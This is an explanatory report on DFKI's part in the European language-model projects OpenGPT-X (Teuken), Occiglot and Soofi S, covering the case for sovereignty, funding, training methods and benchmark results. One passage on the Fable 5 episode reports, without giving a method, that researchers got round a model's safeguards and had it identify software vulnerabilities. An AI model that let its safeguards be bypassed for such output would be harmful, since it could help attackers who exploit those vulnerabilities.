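# DFKI's work on European large language models and digital sovereignty

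## What is DFKI, and why does it want open European language models?

The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, known by its German initials DFKI, is a non-profit research company founded in 1988, with its head office in Kaiserslautern. It is a GmbH, a German limited company, in which public bodies and private firms work together. Since 2022 it has taken part in three projects to build large language models (the kind of program behind ChatGPT) that European firms, authorities and researchers can download and run themselves. DFKI's *Company Profile* lists 29 research departments, about 960 staff and 600 graduate students in Kaiserslautern, Saarbrücken, Bremen, Oldenburg, Osnabrück and Darmstadt, with laboratories in Berlin and Lübeck and a branch in Trier. Much of the work on language models comes from the speech and language technology group in Berlin, where Georg Rehm is a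 principal researcher, and from Kristian Kersting's department in Darmstadt.

DFKI receives no basic institutional funding and depends on the projects it wins, according to its entry in the German parliament's lobby register, *Detailansicht des Registereintrags* (2026). The public grants listed there for 2024 add up to about 73 million euros, including 26.8 million from the federal research ministry, 13.6 million from the economics ministry and 9.8 million from the European Commission. DFKI's total output was 96.2 million euros that year and 93.8 million the next, according to its *Bilanz zum 31. Dezember 2025*. Grants and output follow different accounting rules, but public money clearly pays for most of what DFKI does, so it has an interest in the view that governments should fund European models. DFKI also has ties to American companies. Intel and Google each gave it more than 250,000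 euros for basic research in 2024, and its *Supervisory Board* page lists people from NVIDIA, Google and Intel alongside those from SAP, the Schwarz Group and the research ministry.

### Some terms

A large language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. What it has learned is stored in its parameters, also called weights, which are billions of numbers that training gradually adjusts to improve the predictions. The long first phase of training, on general text, is called pretraining. It produces a base model, which can continue a text but is not very good at following requests. Further training on examples of instructions and good answers turns the base model into an instruct model. Developers with little money often use continued pretraining, which means training somebody else's base model on more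 text, for instance in another language.

Language models can be closed, open-weight or fully open. Closed models, such as those behind Claude and ChatGPT, run on the company's computers, and users send text to them but can't download them. An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download and run, even if the developer discloses nothing about its training. A fully open model also comes with its training code and either its training data or a description of the data detailed enough to audit. The most capable models today come from a few companies, known as frontier labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and their best models are closed.

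Digital sovereignty, a phrase that recurs in all three projects, means the ability of a state, firm or public body to use and control the technology it relies on without a foreign supplier's consent. Some people use the term more loosely. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German industry association Bitkom, says in *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) that a country is sovereign if it has substantial capabilities in key technologies and can freely choose where to buy the rest. By that definition, a German firm can rent an American model without undermining sovereignty, provided it could switch to another supplier.

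### Three projects

OpenGPT-X began in January 2022 with ten partners and a budget of 19 million euros, 14.9 million of it public money, and was planned to run for three years, according to the German science news service idw. TU Dresden (2022) announced that Fraunhofer IAIS, an institute of Germany's largest applied research organisation, would develop the models with DFKI and companies. Rehm led DFKI's share of the work. The project's main product was Teuken-7B, a model with seven billion parameters for the 24 official languages of the EU.

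Occiglot followed in March 2024. It is a research collective without a formal consortium. The idea came largely from DFKI's laboratories in Darmstadt and Berlin, and hessian.AI, the AI centre of the state of Hesse, provided computing time. DFKI has a stronger claim to authorship of Occiglot than of the other two projects.

Soofi (Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models) has run since September 2025. The KI Bundesverband, the German association of AI companies, coordinates it, and its partners include DFKI and several other research institutes, universities and start-ups. DFKI's June 2026 press release on the first model, Soofi S, *Soofi Announces Model for Industrial AI in Europe*, lists four people from DFKI: its chief executive Antonio Krüger, Philipp Slusallek, Daniel Porta and Simon Ostermann. It lists Kersting under the Technical University of Darmstadt, where he also works.

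### Small languages

DFKI's researchers have developed the argument from language most fully. In *Are Multilingual Language Models an Off-ramp for Under-resourced Languages?*, Rehm, Grützner-Zahn and Barth (2025) start from the goal of digital language equality by 2030, meaning that every European language should have enough technology to survive and prosper in digital life. All three are at DFKI, and Rehm is also at Humboldt University in Berlin. Their position paper contains no new experiments. They assess how well each language is currently supported using a dashboard that scores languages by the roughly 18,000 datasets and tools in a European catalogue, and then review other researchers' findings.

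In February 2025 the dashboard showed English far ahead, followed by German, Spanish and French, and then a long tail of other languages. The main obstacle is data, since many languages lack enough text to train a model of their own. Rehm and his colleagues therefore propose training one model on many languages and relying on transfer, in which the model applies much of what it learned from large languages to small ones. Transfer seems to work better between languages that are similar or share a script. More text in the small language also helps, up to a point that depends on the model's capacity. Rehm and his colleagues had earlier helped to draft a large EU funding programme for language technology, but by 2025 they thought it unlikely to be funded, and they present the multilingual model as the pragmatic substitute.

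They are hopeful, but not certain, that the answer to the question in the title is yes. Nobody yet knows how much text a model needs to learn a small language, how many languages one model should cover, or whether English is the best language to transfer from. The usual tests are often translated from English, with American assumptions left in.

Some of the paper's evidence is awkward for its argument. Llama, from the US company Meta, and Gemma 2, from Google, both do well in languages such as Slovenian and Romanian, although Google describes Gemma's training text as mainly English. Rehm and colleagues respond that models with a more even mix of languages can compete with the English-heavy ones and sometimes beat them. The evaluation they cite is tied to OpenGPT-X, which also paid for their paper, so this is partly a project's judgement of its own field. In some later work, DFKI researchers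 found American models good enough to choose for a multilingual task. In a study that DFKI describes in the 2026 issue of its magazine, *Wie KI sich in der Welt orientiert*, they and partners in Brno and Bratislava had four open models, including Llama and Gemma, write training examples in eleven languages, among them Welsh, Slovenian and Telugu. Systems trained on these examples recognised what a user wants almost as well as systems trained on human-labelled ones, though the gap stayed wide for the most poorly served languages.

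German is the second-best supported language on the dashboard. The language argument therefore supports Occiglot and OpenGPT-X, which aimed to cover all 24 official EU languages, but it is a weak case for Soofi S, whose training text was mostly English and German.

### Research

Occiglot made a different case in the mission statement that accompanied its first models. It says that serious research needs direct access to language models and their training data. Occiglot does not explain why, but some reasons are easy to see. A scientist who can reach a model only through a company's website sees its answers but not its parameters, and the company may change or withdraw the model between two runs of the same experiment. Open weights solve these problems, but researchers also need the training data. If a test's questions were in the training text, a high score may reflect memory, and outsiders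 cannot check this without the data. Similarly, until Google publishes Gemma's training text, nobody outside the company can say how much Slovenian text the model needed to become good at the language, which is the kind of thing Rehm and his colleagues want to know.

This seems to me-too sceptics the least glamorous argument of the lot, and it is probably the soundest.

However, Occiglot's first models met only half of the standard. Occiglot built them by further pretraining Mistral-7B, a model from the French company Mistral, which has not published the text it trained the model on.

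### Dependence

The third argument is about money and power, and it predates ChatGPT. In January 2022, Nicolas Flores-Herr of Fraunhofer IAIS called a European language model imperative for "digital sovereignty and market independence", as TU Dresden reported. At Occiglot's launch two years later, Rehm called European models key to the continent's competitiveness and its sovereignty in AI. Kersting asked for computing infrastructure and for models that are accessible and affordable for companies. In these statements, both from DFKI's *Occiglot* press release, neither Rehm nor Kersting explains how the dependence causes harm.

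The KI Bundesverband's November 2025 announcement of Soofi, *Rückenwind für die KI-Entwicklung in Deutschland und Europa*, came closer to explaining the mechanism. It compared AI with cloud computing, saying that German companies build their applications on foreign base models, part of the value goes abroad, and the companies become mere users of a core technology. Krüger's June 2026 statement on Soofi S is more general. He said that the model shows Europe "holds the keys to the next generation of AI technologies", and that models combining performance with transparency are a means of building an independent infrastructure. His argument is thin because it asserts the link between an open model and independence without showing it.

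The 2026 editorial in DFKI's magazine warns that anyone who sees AI only as a global race for scale will end up following a course of development set by others. It argues that Europe should invest in the next generation of systems: small specialised models, energy-efficient computing, and hybrids of machine learning with explicit knowledge. On this view, sovereignty begins with the ability to decide for oneself what future systems are built on. This argument supports investing in research capacity more than in any particular model.

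### The loss of Claude Fable 5

The argument gained a real example in the same month as Krüger's statement. On 9 June 2026, the US company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and, for a small group of partners, Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with fewer safeguards. Three days later, the US government ordered Anthropic not to give any foreign national access to either model, inside or outside the country, including its own foreign employees. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the order came from the Commerce Department, which used export controls meant for national security. Other Claude models stayed available, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

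Anthropic switched both models off for all users, Americans included, because it had no reliable way to check nationality on the spot, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Many European accounts, including Ermisch's *AI made in Germany* (2026) and the French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026), instead describe a cut-off for customers outside the United States. The cause of the order was a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and had it identify software vulnerabilities. Anthropic objected that weaker models could find the same ones, but it complied and built a new filter. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 came back on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

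The US attached conditions when it lifted its restrictions on Anthropic's models. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, cites a letter in which Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick listed Anthropic's promises, including one to cooperate with the government on protocols for future models, and said the department could reimpose the restrictions. In the same weeks, OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the government's request. Some European lawmakers spoke of a "kill switch".

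Until then, advocates of European models had been arguing that Washington might cut off access to American ones. Now they could point to an order that took effect within hours, with no notice to customers and no contract that could have protected them. The damage was probably small, because Fable 5 had been on the market for three days, so few firms can have built much on it, and the older models kept running. The episode is good evidence that Washington can interrupt access, but it is little help in estimating the harm a long interruption would do. Soofi S would not have filled the gap, since it is a much smaller model for industrial uses and cannot replace a frontier lab's best model.

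DFKI's response went beyond language models. A week after the order, it told Kaufmann that it was about to found a Franco-German AI centre with Inria, the French public institute for computer science. It said Europe needs four things: more investment capital; more data centres, energy and chips; a less fragmented single market; and more demand from European customers. Chips may be the hardest of these to secure. In October 2026 the German government announced a deal with the US chipmaker Nvidia for more AI hardware. In *Kooperation der Bundesregierung mit Nvidia und europäische KI-Souveränität*, Glauner, Ommer and colleagues (2026) considered the deal sensible but no replacement for sovereignty in hardware and software.

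### Why not use the open models that already exist?

Anyone can already download a capable model, such as Llama or Gemma from the United States, DeepSeek from China, or one of Mistral's models from France. A company that runs a copy on its own server sends no data abroad, and an order from the US government can't delete the file, so keeping a copy is the cheapest protection against another Fable 5. Ermisch lists five advantages of Soofi over ChatGPT, and three of them (control of data, control of costs and low political risk) apply to more or less any open-weight model.

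The usual reply is that the makers of these models do not disclose their training data. Ermisch writes that DeepSeek users cannot know what may have been censored. Jörg Bienert, spokesperson for the Soofi consortium, says the consortium publishes the data needed to recreate its model.

This reply is strong for research, for the reasons that apply to Gemma's Slovenian. It is weaker for a company or a public authority. Disclosing the training data helps a lawyer who wants to know whether a model has absorbed copyrighted or personal text. But nobody can read the 27 trillion tokens that went into Soofi S, and a user who suspects censorship can learn a good deal by asking the model about the subjects in question. Disclosure also gives no protection against a cut-off, because a downloaded model runs just as well when its training data is secret.

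Transparency is not unique to European models either. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, has published its OLMo models with their data and code since 2024, so someone who only wants a fully open model does not need a European one.

Meta, Google or DeepSeek can stop releasing weights whenever they like, and a model downloaded in 2026 will be out of date before long. Europe would then need people who know how to train a model from scratch, and they learn that by doing it. Flores-Herr gave this as one of his reasons for Soofi, saying the project would keep highly motivated talent in Germany. This is the best answer to the objection, and it fits the DFKI editorial's idea of sovereignty as an ability. It is also expensive, because the skill lasts only as long as somebody pays for the next model, and the economics ministry's 20 million euros for Soofi covered the work only to the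 end of July 2026.

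## What did OpenGPT-X and Occiglot build, and how well did their models do?

OpenGPT-X trained Teuken-7B from scratch, while Occiglot trained the existing model Mistral-7B further in other languages. Training from scratch costs more, but it lets developers choose all the training text and design their own tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. Both sets of models are now old and are mainly of interest for comparing the advantages and drawbacks of the two approaches.

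### OpenGPT-X and DFKI's part in it

The University of Bonn's *OpenGPT-X releases European AI language model Teuken-7B* (2024) lists the project's ten partners: the Fraunhofer institutes IAIS and IIS, the research centre Forschungszentrum Jülich, TU Dresden, DFKI, the KI Bundesverband, the cloud company IONOS, the AI company Aleph Alpha, the insurance-claims firm ControlExpert and the public broadcaster WDR. The two Fraunhofer institutes led the consortium. Fraunhofer IAIS's *Multilingual and Open Source* gives the project's end date as 31 March 2025, three months later than first planned.

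DFKI worked more on data and evaluation than on training. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (Ali, Fromm et al., 2024) lists 41 authors, four of them at DFKI: Pedro Ortiz Suarez, Malte Ostendorff, Fabio Barth and Georg Rehm. OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken-7B-instruct-commercial-v0.4* lists Ortiz Suarez and Ostendorff under data, Barth under evaluation and Rehm under management, with nobody from DFKI on the model-training team.

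Three of the four also co-wrote *Data Processing for the OpenGPT-X Model Family* (Brandizzi, Abdelwahab and colleagues, 2024), which describes how the project prepared its data. The project divided its text into curated datasets and web data. The curated datasets, such as Wikipedia, scientific articles, books and source code, needed little filtering, but the team rejected any that failed a single item on a checklist covering licences, data protection, language and quality. The much larger set of web data came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and the team filtered it heavily and removed duplicates.

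Ostendorff and Rehm had also looked for a way to avoid training from scratch. Their 2023 method, cross-lingual and progressive transfer learning, starts from a large English model and a small model in the target language. The new large model keeps the English model's inner layers and takes the starting values for its vocabulary from both models. They reported that this can take up to 80% fewer training steps than starting from random values. OpenGPT-X did not build Teuken that way, and the idea is closer to what Occiglot did later.

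### How OpenGPT-X made Teuken

Ali and colleagues trained Teuken on six trillion tokens in the 24 official EU languages, about 87% of them from the web. They lowered English's share relative to the raw data and raised the shares of the other languages, but English still makes up 41.7% of the tokens, followed by French (9.1%), German (8.7%) and Spanish (8.0%). Another 7.5% is programming code. The abstract's "around 60% non-English data" therefore includes code, and text in other human languages is about 51%. Irish makes up 0.01%, or roughly 700 million tokens.

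The team originally planned to stop training at three trillion tokens. Shortly before that point, it tried continuing with the existing mix of languages and, separately, with FineWeb-EDU, a collection of English-only educational web pages. The English-only continuation did about 3% better on average across languages and tests. The team used the English collection and went on to six trillion tokens. The result is good evidence for the transfer between languages on which Rehm's argument for multilingual models relies. It is also slightly awkward for a project meant to reduce the weight of English, since good English text seems to have helped Teuken's Finnish and Estonian more than more of the multilingual mix did.

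The paper reports that in trials on a smaller model, some of the best results came from a learning rate (the size of the adjustment at each training step) four times higher than the one Meta had used for Llama 2. The team kept to Meta's rate anyway because of "our inexperience at training at this scale" and the risk of a failed run. This passage could be used to defend such projects as a way to acquire skills, though it also suggests that a second attempt would have produced a better model for the same money.

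The model covers 24 languages but learned to follow instructions from examples in four. The first stage of this training used examples in English and German. The second stage, which used pairs of better and worse answers, added French and Italian.

### Fertility

A tokenizer made for English has single tokens for common English words but has to break many Finnish or Hungarian words into fragments. Researchers measure this by fertility, the average number of tokens per word:

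F = T / W

Here T is the number of tokens in a text and W the number of words. Fertility affects cost because a model processes text token by token. It also affects how many words fit into the context window, which is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Teuken's window is 4,096 tokens. For example, it would hold about 2,730 words at a fertility of 1.5 (4,096 divided by 1.5), but only about 1,640 at 2.5. A user would also pay for two-thirds more tokens at the higher fertility to process the same document.

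OpenGPT-X trained its tokenizer on an equal number of documents in each of the 24 languages. Ali and colleagues compared it with other tokenizers on 2,000 sentences translated into all of these languages. In 19 of the 24, Teuken's fertility was similar to or lower than that of the others, with the clearest gains in languages with long words, such as Finnish, German and Hungarian. Lower fertility lets more text fit into the context window, but no tokenizer could make up the difference between Teuken and the later European model described in *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), whose window of 32,000 tokens is nearly eight times as long.

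### Teuken's scores

OpenGPT-X tested its models on translations of well-known English benchmarks. ARC consists of school science questions. In HellaSwag, the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description. TruthfulQA contains questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions, and MMLU contains exam questions from many subjects. Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues, including Barth of DFKI, had translated these tests into 20 languages with DeepL for *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024). Including English, the tests cover 21 of the EU's 24 official languages, but not Irish, Maltese or Croatian. The scores therefore don't measure how well Teuken handles Irish and Maltese, the two languages with the least text in its training data.

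The table gives the accuracy, in per cent, that Ali and colleagues report for five instruct models. Salamandra is a multilingual model from the Barcelona Supercomputing Center. The six largest languages are English, German, French, Italian, Spanish and Portuguese.

| Model | ARC | HellaSwag | TruthfulQA | MMLU | Average, 21 languages | Average, 6 largest | Average, other 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
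| Teuken-7B (0.6) | 59.0 | 66.3 | 57.3 | 45.4 | 57.0 | 59.8 | 55.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56.3 | 57.9 | 53.2 | 57.6 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 53.8 |
| Salamandra-7B | 59.5 | 63.7 | 48.2 | 45.9 | 54.3 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| Mistral-7B (0.3) | 53.0 | 53.8 | 54.8 | 49.1 | 52.7 | 61.3 | 49.2 |
| Occiglot-7B-eu5 | 48.4 | 51.9 | 47.1 | 42.8 | 47.5 | 58.3 | 43.2 |

Teuken comes out slightly ahead of Llama overall, although Meta trained Llama on 15 trillion tokens, two and a half times as many as Teuken. It does best in the languages of the Baltic states, averaging 53.7% in Latvian against Llama's 46.9%, with similar gaps in Lithuanian and Estonian. In the six largest languages it is behind both Llama and Mistral. On MMLU it trails Llama by 12 points overall and is behind in all 21 languages, including Latvian, so Llama seems to have more knowledge even in languages it handles less well.

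Teuken's narrow overall lead appeared only after instruction training. As base models, Teuken scored 52.0% and Llama 54.8%. Instruction training raised Teuken's TruthfulQA score by 12 points but did not change its MMLU score. The training data included examples from ARC and HellaSwag, and Ali and colleagues do not say whether these came from the benchmarks' training sets. Even if they did, practice on a test's format can raise a model's score without making it much more capable.

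The choice of comparison models also helped Teuken. Ali and colleagues included only models of up to eight billion parameters and left out those trained on a larger model's outputs. This excluded Google's nine-billion-parameter Gemma 2, which Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues had found more consistent than Llama across the 21 languages, though Llama was better at mathematics.

Teuken is weakest at mathematics and programming, and OpenGPT-X states on the model cards that Teuken is not meant for either. On another test in five languages, with GPT-4 grading free-form answers, it did well in writing and role play but noticeably worse in maths and code. On a toxicity test, also in five languages, it produced toxic text about 8% of the time, against 17% for Llama.

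Press material for the earlier version 0.4 made Teuken look better than the full results did. The chart in Fraunhofer IAIS's announcement shows the research edition ahead of all models of similar size, but it averages only ARC, HellaSwag and TruthfulQA. The commercial edition, which Fraunhofer describes as roughly comparable to the research edition, scored 53.1% on all four tests, below Llama and Salamandra.

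### How good are the translated tests?

Thellmann, Fromm and colleagues checked their benchmarks against Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers without knowing which model wrote which. The correlations between test scores and human votes across 17 models were encouraging, ranging from 0.57 in Czech to 0.90 in Polish. But only eight languages had enough votes for the comparison, and they did not include Estonian, Latvian or Lithuanian, where Teuken does best.

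*Diagnosing Translated Benchmarks* (Thellmann, Stadler and Färber, April 2026) audited the translations. Three language models marked the errors in each item, and an item counted as clean if at least two of them marked none. By this standard 72.6% of ARC was clean, along with about two-thirds of MMLU and TruthfulQA, but only 19.3% of HellaSwag. Most of the mistranslations in HellaSwag damaged the meaning, and in Latvian they affected about three-quarters of the items. There was no large-scale human check of the models' judgments. Thellmann and Stadler had also helped make the benchmarks, though that gave them little reason to exaggerate the faults.

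Teuken's lead over Llama is widest on HellaSwag, at eight points. All the models faced the same faulty items, so the errors need not favour Teuken, but it is hard to know what a lead on such a test means. Teuken's overall lead depends on HellaSwag, since Llama averages 55.7% on the other three tests and Teuken 53.9%. Its lead in Estonian, Latvian and Lithuanian is more robust. Without HellaSwag, that lead shrinks to about four points, but on ARC, the cleanest of the tests, it is around nine. Teuken is probably better than Llama-3.1-8B in these languages, except on questions that require specialised knowledge.

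### Two versions, two sets of terms

OpenGPT-X released version 0.4 of its model in November 2024, after training it on four trillion tokens. The release included two instruct models. One was for research only, because some of its instruction data could not be used commercially. The other was under Apache 2.0, a permissive licence that lets companies use, change and sell the software. The base model was available only on request.

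Version 0.6, trained on six trillion tokens, scored 57.0% as an instruct model. Anyone can download its base model, but OpenGPT-X's *Model Card for Teuken 7B-base-v0.6* says it is intended for private, non-commercial, research and educational use. A company that wants clear permission for commercial use therefore has to fall back on version 0.4, which scored 53.1%. This is odd, because the economics ministry funded the project partly to strengthen German business.

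### Occiglot's route

Occiglot continued Mistral-7B's pretraining on text that was mostly in a language other than English. The French model's extra text, for example, was about 52% French, 34% English and 13% code, according to Occiglot. The English is included because a model can lose some of what it learned earlier as its parameters adjust to new text, and mixing in the original language limits the loss. *Optimizing LLMs for Italian* (2025), which adapts the same Mistral model, also uses such a mixture.

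Occiglot's first release had ten checkpoints, a base and an instruct version of each of five models. Four of the models cover English and one other language (German, French, Spanish or Italian), and the fifth, eu5, covers all five languages. Training them took 700 billion additional tokens in total, less than an eighth of what Teuken needed. All ten have an Apache 2.0 licence, so Occiglot did better than Teuken 0.6 on licensing. But Occiglot kept Mistral's tokenizer, and continued pretraining alone does not change fertility, so a German company pays for as many tokens per word as with the original Mistral.

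In 2024 the team entered its German and Spanish models in WMT24, an annual machine translation competition. Nine of the resulting paper's eleven authors were at DFKI, a very different proportion from the Teuken paper. *Occiglot at WMT24* (Avramidis, Grützner-Zahn et al., 2024) reports a score of 0.539 for English to German on COMET-Kiwi, an automatic estimate of translation quality. The top system scored 0.723, GPT-4 0.700 and Mistral-7B 0.429. The team reasonably takes the improvement over Mistral as a sign that its training worked, but it compared an instruct model with a base model. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of continued pretraining from that of the instruction examples, which included over 2,000 German translations.

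The low score was partly due to hundreds of empty outputs. The model tended to keep writing after the translation, and the script that cut off the surplus probably failed in some cases. The model did better on a separate test of 4,448 grammatical and lexical problems, getting 72.8% correct. It handled false friends (words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning) well, but did badly on quotation marks and idioms. Avramidis and colleagues also worry about its 67% on negation, though that figure comes from only 18 sentences.

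### What the extra training cost

Occiglot's eu5 instruct model averages 58.3% in the six largest languages, close to Teuken, but only 47.5% across all 21. The simplest explanation is that it had extra training in only five languages, all among those six. It averages 43.2% in the other fifteen. In Estonian it gets 29% on ARC, where guessing among four answers would give 25%.

Lack of training only partly explains Occiglot's weakness in those languages, because Mistral-7B had no special training in them either and does better. The fairest comparison is between the base models. Occiglot scores about one point higher than Mistral in German and Italian, the same in Spanish, one point lower in French, and five points lower in both English and the fifteen other languages. Its German HellaSwag score is eight points higher but its German MMLU score is four points lower, which may mean that it gained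 fluency and lost some knowledge. Ali and colleagues tested a later version of Mistral than the one Occiglot started from, which may account for part of the difference. Still, the pattern looks like forgetting, which is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to reach 24 languages by adapting one model a few languages at a time.

*EuroLLM-9B* (2025), a paper by a rival team, reports scores for the eu5 base model in Bulgarian, Czech and Danish that are within a point of those from Ali and colleagues on all four tests. This suggests that OpenGPT-X ran the tests properly, but the doubts about HellaSwag remain because the two teams may well have used the same translations.

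### Since 2024

Occiglot had planned bilingual models for nine more languages, from Dutch to Ukrainian, and then a combined model that would send each text to components specialized in its language. None of these seem to have appeared. In May 2024 the group released Occiglot-Fineweb, a collection of about 230 million cleaned documents in ten languages, along with German models made with DiscoResearch from Meta's Llama 3. A second version of the dataset followed in November 2024. There are signs of work on benchmark datasets in 2025, but none of a new language model. In March 2026 the European Open Source AI Index still listed only the original eu5 model, had found no training code, and described the technical report as forthcoming.

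Others have taken up the 24-language goal, while several of the German partners moved on to Soofi, whose model is mostly German and English. Slator, a news site for the translation industry, reports that the European Commission has released its own language model to organisations based in the EU and has chosen a consortium called EUROPA to build an open-source model for all 24 languages. The Commission's translators have also produced a new multilingual benchmark, EU MMLU.

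## What is Soofi S, and how sovereign and open is it?

Soofi S is a language model for German and English with 31.6 billion parameters. A German consortium trained it from scratch in spring 2026 in Deutsche Telekom's data centre in Munich. It is much stronger than Teuken-7B, and its makers have published an unusually full account of its training data.

### The consortium and DFKI's part

Six research institutions and two start-ups set out to build a model with 100 billion parameters, according to heise's *Soofi*. The economics ministry provided 20 million euros through 8ra, which the KI Bundesverband describes as an initiative of twelve EU states and companies for connected European cloud services. Leibniz University Hannover hired Telekom to supply the computing, and TelecomDrive's *Telekom trains the language model of the future in its AI factory* puts the contract in the "tens of millions".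 Computing therefore probably took a large part of the grant, unless other money paid for it. Soofi S, the first model, has just under a third of the announced 100 billion parameters.

*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek et al., 2026), the technical report on the base model, has 31 authors, four of them at DFKI: Lukas Helff, Daniil Gurgurov, Simon Ostermann and Kristian Kersting. Helff and Kersting also work at TU Darmstadt, whose *AI for Europe* (2026) presents the work of Kersting's group as the university's. The appendix on who did what lists Gurgurov under data collection and Ostermann and Kersting under advice and strategy. Helff is in the core team but has no task listed there. All three technical leads and all four people who ran the training are at Fraunhofer IAIS.

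DFKI's share in the base model was therefore small, but it may have done more on the later versions. Daniel Porta, one of the DFKI people in the June press release, is not an author of the technical report. That month, however, he was updating the collection of test versions on *Sovereign Open Source Foundation Models*, Soofi's page on the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### How the model works

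A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the chip has to read parameters from memory. Soofi S is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only a small part of the model's parameters for each token, while a conventional "dense" model uses all of them. Of its 52 layers, 23 each contain 128 small networks, called experts, and a component called the router picks six of them for each token. Two more experts in each of these layers work on every token. In total, about 3.2 billion of the 31.6 billion parameters are active for each token.

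This saves computation but not memory. The next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay loaded, which takes about 63 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

Long texts also require more memory. Most language models rely on attention, in which the model compares each new token with every earlier one. Each attention layer therefore stores numbers called keys and values for every token so far, and this cache grows with the text. Soofi S has only six attention layers. The remaining 23 layers use a design called Mamba, which keeps a running summary and updates it with each token. The summary has a fixed size, so a Mamba layer's memory use doesn't grow with the text.

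The size of the cache follows from the figures that Droste and colleagues give for the design. Each attention layer has two sets of keys and values, called heads, with 128 numbers in each, and a number takes two bytes:

6 layers × 2 (keys and values) × 2 heads × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 6,144 bytes per token

A text of 40,000 tokens therefore needs about 246 megabytes. The dense models in the comparison need 11 to 53 times as much, or roughly 3 to 13 gigabytes, and a company needs that amount for each user it serves. With 32 texts of this length running at once on one chip, Soofi S generated about 4,800 tokens per second. That was nine times as many as Ministral 3 14B, a dense model from Mistral, and nearly twice as many as Alibaba's Qwen3.5 35B-A3B, which also activates about three billion parameters per token.

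Soofi S can take in up to a million tokens, but it handles some long-text tasks much worse than others. The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* (2026) reports its results on RULER, a set of long-text tests. When the model had to pick out frequent words in a text, its hit rate fell to about 3% beyond 32,000 tokens. NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which has the same design, reached 60 to 64%, so the design is not the cause. The team thinks the long training documents lacked exercises in extracting information. The two models did about equally well on the other twelve RULER tasks.

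### The training data

The consortium trained Soofi S in three phases, on 26.68 trillion tokens in total. The first phase used about 20 trillion tokens of varied text, 7.2% of it German. In the second phase, of 6.58 trillion tokens, the team kept only its best sources, added more code and worked exercises, and raised the German share to 15.3%. The last phase, of about 0.1 trillion tokens, adapted the model to very long documents.

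Together, these shares make German about 9% of Soofi S's training text, hardly more than the 8.7% in Teuken's, but Soofi S was trained on more than four times as much German. Good German text was hard to find in that quantity, so the team trained on its best German web pages more than eight times in the first phase, and it also added synthetic German text and machine translations of English pages. Droste and colleagues call the supply of high-quality German data the main bottleneck for further gains.

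Some critics thought Soofi S had been trained on too much text for its size. They cited the Chinchilla scaling laws, published by Google DeepMind in 2022, which put the best ratio at about 20 tokens per parameter. Soofi S had over 800 per parameter and over 8,000 per active parameter. Michael Fromm, one of the technical leads, told The Decoder that the old laws do not apply to mixtures of experts. The Chinchilla ratio also gives the best model only for a fixed training budget, without counting the cost of running it afterwards. It makes sense to spend more on training and keep the model small if many companies are supposed to run it cheaply.

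### How well it does

Droste and colleagues tested Soofi S and 15 other base models with the same prompts and settings. The table gives some of the results, in per cent. The English and German columns show averages over a set of tests in each language. GLP-DE measures proficiency in German, MATH-DE consists of competition mathematics in German, and LBPP is a programming test whose makers took care to avoid contamination (test questions ending up in training data). Apertus is a Swiss model from ETH Zurich and EPFL.

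| Model | English | German | GLP-DE | MATH-DE | LBPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soofi S | 77.3 | 85.3 | 88.8 | 56.0 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3.5 35B-A3B | 81.3 | 87.6 | 94.0 | 76.5 | 32.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 79.0 | 85.1 | 88.3 | 65.6 | 22.4 |
| Ministral 3 14B | 77.8 | 84.3 | 89.5 | 55.1 | 27.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 76.7 | 80.7 | 73.7 | 58.1 | 38.1 |
| Apertus 70B | 71.1 | 79.4 | 81.2 | 29.0 | 6.4 |
| EuroLLM-22B | 68.9 | 76.7 | 78.2 | 28.4 | 10.7 |
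| Olmo 3 32B | 75.8 | 74.7 | 73.0 | 48.5 | 32.1 |

Among the models that come with an account of their training data, Soofi S is clearly the best in German and slightly ahead of Olmo in English. Some of the other claims need qualifying. DFKI and its partners wrote in the June press release that Soofi S leads its peer group in German, but Qwen3.5 scores higher with about the same number of active parameters. The technical report's claim that Soofi S beats every "European sovereign baseline" leaves out Ministral, a French model that scores half a point higher in English. Droste and colleagues also claim the best code results of all 16 models, based on averages of two older tests, HumanEval and MBPP, and their German versions. Those averages exclude LBPP, on which Soofi S scores seven points below Nemotron.

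The comparison with Nemotron is the most informative because Soofi S has the same design, so the gap between their scores must come from the training. The consortium's training added 15 points in German proficiency and 4.6 points to the German average, with no loss in the English average. This is good evidence that a fairly modest amount of extra German makes a large difference, at least in a model that starts with as little German as Nemotron.

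The comparison is not fully controlled, because the amount of text and the training schedule may also have differed. The consortium's data included reworded practice questions from 25 standard benchmarks, in English and German. NVIDIA had also used benchmark-based exercises, but some of the German gain may still come from practice with the test formats.

### The contaminated benchmark

The team wanted these practice questions to come only from those that benchmark makers set aside for training. Shortly after the report was released in July 2026, outsiders looking through the published dataset found reworded questions from GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, in English and in German translation. The team had then tested the model on these same questions.

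This happened because Hugging Face files GPQA's whole test set under the default name "train", even though GPQA has no training questions. The team's software selected data by that name and so included the test set. A full check found the same mistake with three more benchmarks, TruthfulQA, BLiMP and Inverse Scaling, none of which was part of the evaluation.

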